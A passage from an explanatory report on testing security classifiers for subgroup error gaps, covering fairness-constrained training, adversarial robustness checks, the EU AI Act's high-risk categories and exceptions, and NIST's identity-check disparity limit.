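They also trained classifiers that had to keep the false positive version of the measure below a limit, usually 0.01. Each time the solver found a candidate classifier, it searched for a subgroup over the limit and added a rule against that gap. It never needed more than 47 rules, even with 56 million possible subgroups. On new data, the measure mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit.

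A limit of 0.01 would be far too loose for a login check. The measure multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size, so a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% could flag every honest member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of users and still pass. A security service would need a much lower limit, or a separate one for small subgroups.

None of these experiments used security data or attacked the classifier, but the search could be adapted to test robustness. A tester could take attacks that the classifier caught in plain form, disguise them, and compare the victims of those that then got through with the victims of those that were still caught. The classifier's robustness may differ for the subgroup with the largest discrepancy, and the tester could check this with new attacks.

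Once a search has found a subgroup that the classifier handles badly, the next step is to find out why. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) describes a search for subgroups in which one input has an unusually large influence. In data on criminal defendants, the number of earlier offences mattered much more for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. Training a separate model for them cut their false positive rate by 7.5%. In a login check, a similar search might reveal that a new internet address counts too heavily against people who use mobile connections. An unusually large influence is only a clue, since it can occur without any gap in error rates.

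### Acceptable gaps and future attackers

A test can measure a gap but cannot show whether it is acceptable. Under the rule by Menghani and colleagues described in the theory section, the gap may be no larger than some multiple of the difference between the groups' base rates, and the service chooses the multiple. In the invented table, the new source produced a gap of 3 points. If the base rates differed by 1 point, the classifier would fail at a service that allowed twice that difference and pass at one that allowed four times. People can reasonably disagree about which multiple is right.

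A test also can't predict which new disguises attackers will try, or against which group. A service can find new gaps sooner by repeating the test whenever it retrains the classifier or discovers a new type of attack, but the first victims of a new disguise will still be attacked before the test includes it.

### Who has to test

The EU's AI Act imposes its main testing duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, and makers must guard against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The Act also requires makers to look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

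Together, these duties could support a test like the one in the table above, but what counts as "appropriate" robustness is still unclear. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards meant to spell out the rules for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of the uses relevant here, partly because the standards were delayed.

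Even then, the duties will probably not apply to most security classifiers. The Act has a closed list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how three exceptions work.

| Exception | Examples in the draft | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Matching a traveller's face to their passport, or logging in to a service by face | Confirming a claimed identity must be the only purpose. Also searching a criminal database would make the system high-risk |
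| Cybersecurity tools in critical infrastructure | Detecting unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses | The tool must have no direct role in physical safety |
| Financial fraud detection | Spotting forged identity documents or bank statements | Detecting fraud must be the main purpose |

The argument for the first exception is that verification affects fundamental rights much less than cameras that identify crowds without their involvement. The comparison is fair, but it largely leaves out the harm to someone whom the check repeatedly rejects.

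The fraud exception is harder to defend. An AI system that rejects a loan applicant who seems unlikely to repay is high-risk, but one that rejects the same applicant for suspected fraud is not, even if its output later feeds into a credit score. The applicant is denied the loan either way, and experiments with bank data found much higher false positive rates for older applicants. Extra duties could slow banks' response to new types of fraud, but that is a better reason to keep the test quick than to require no test at all.

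Some security classifiers could still fall under the rules as part of a larger system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, several components would count as one system if their combined output influences a high-risk decision, such as whether someone qualifies for public benefits. An identity check built into such a system might be covered. The draft was issued for consultation, so the final version may treat these cases differently.

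The July 2026 amendment allows companies to use sensitive data to test classifiers outside the high-risk list for bias, but states that they are not required to do such testing.

In the US, NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines, which federal agencies follow for their online services, are more specific about face and fingerprint checks. Under their 25% limit (see the section on volunteer tests), a check that wrongly rejects 4% of people overall may wrongly reject no more than 5% of any group. Even if the overall rate were known exactly, reliably distinguishing a group's 5% rate from 4% would take about 3,700 people from that group, almost as many as GSA recruited for its whole study. A check could also meet this limit in ordinary conditions but protect one group much less well once impostors adapt to it.
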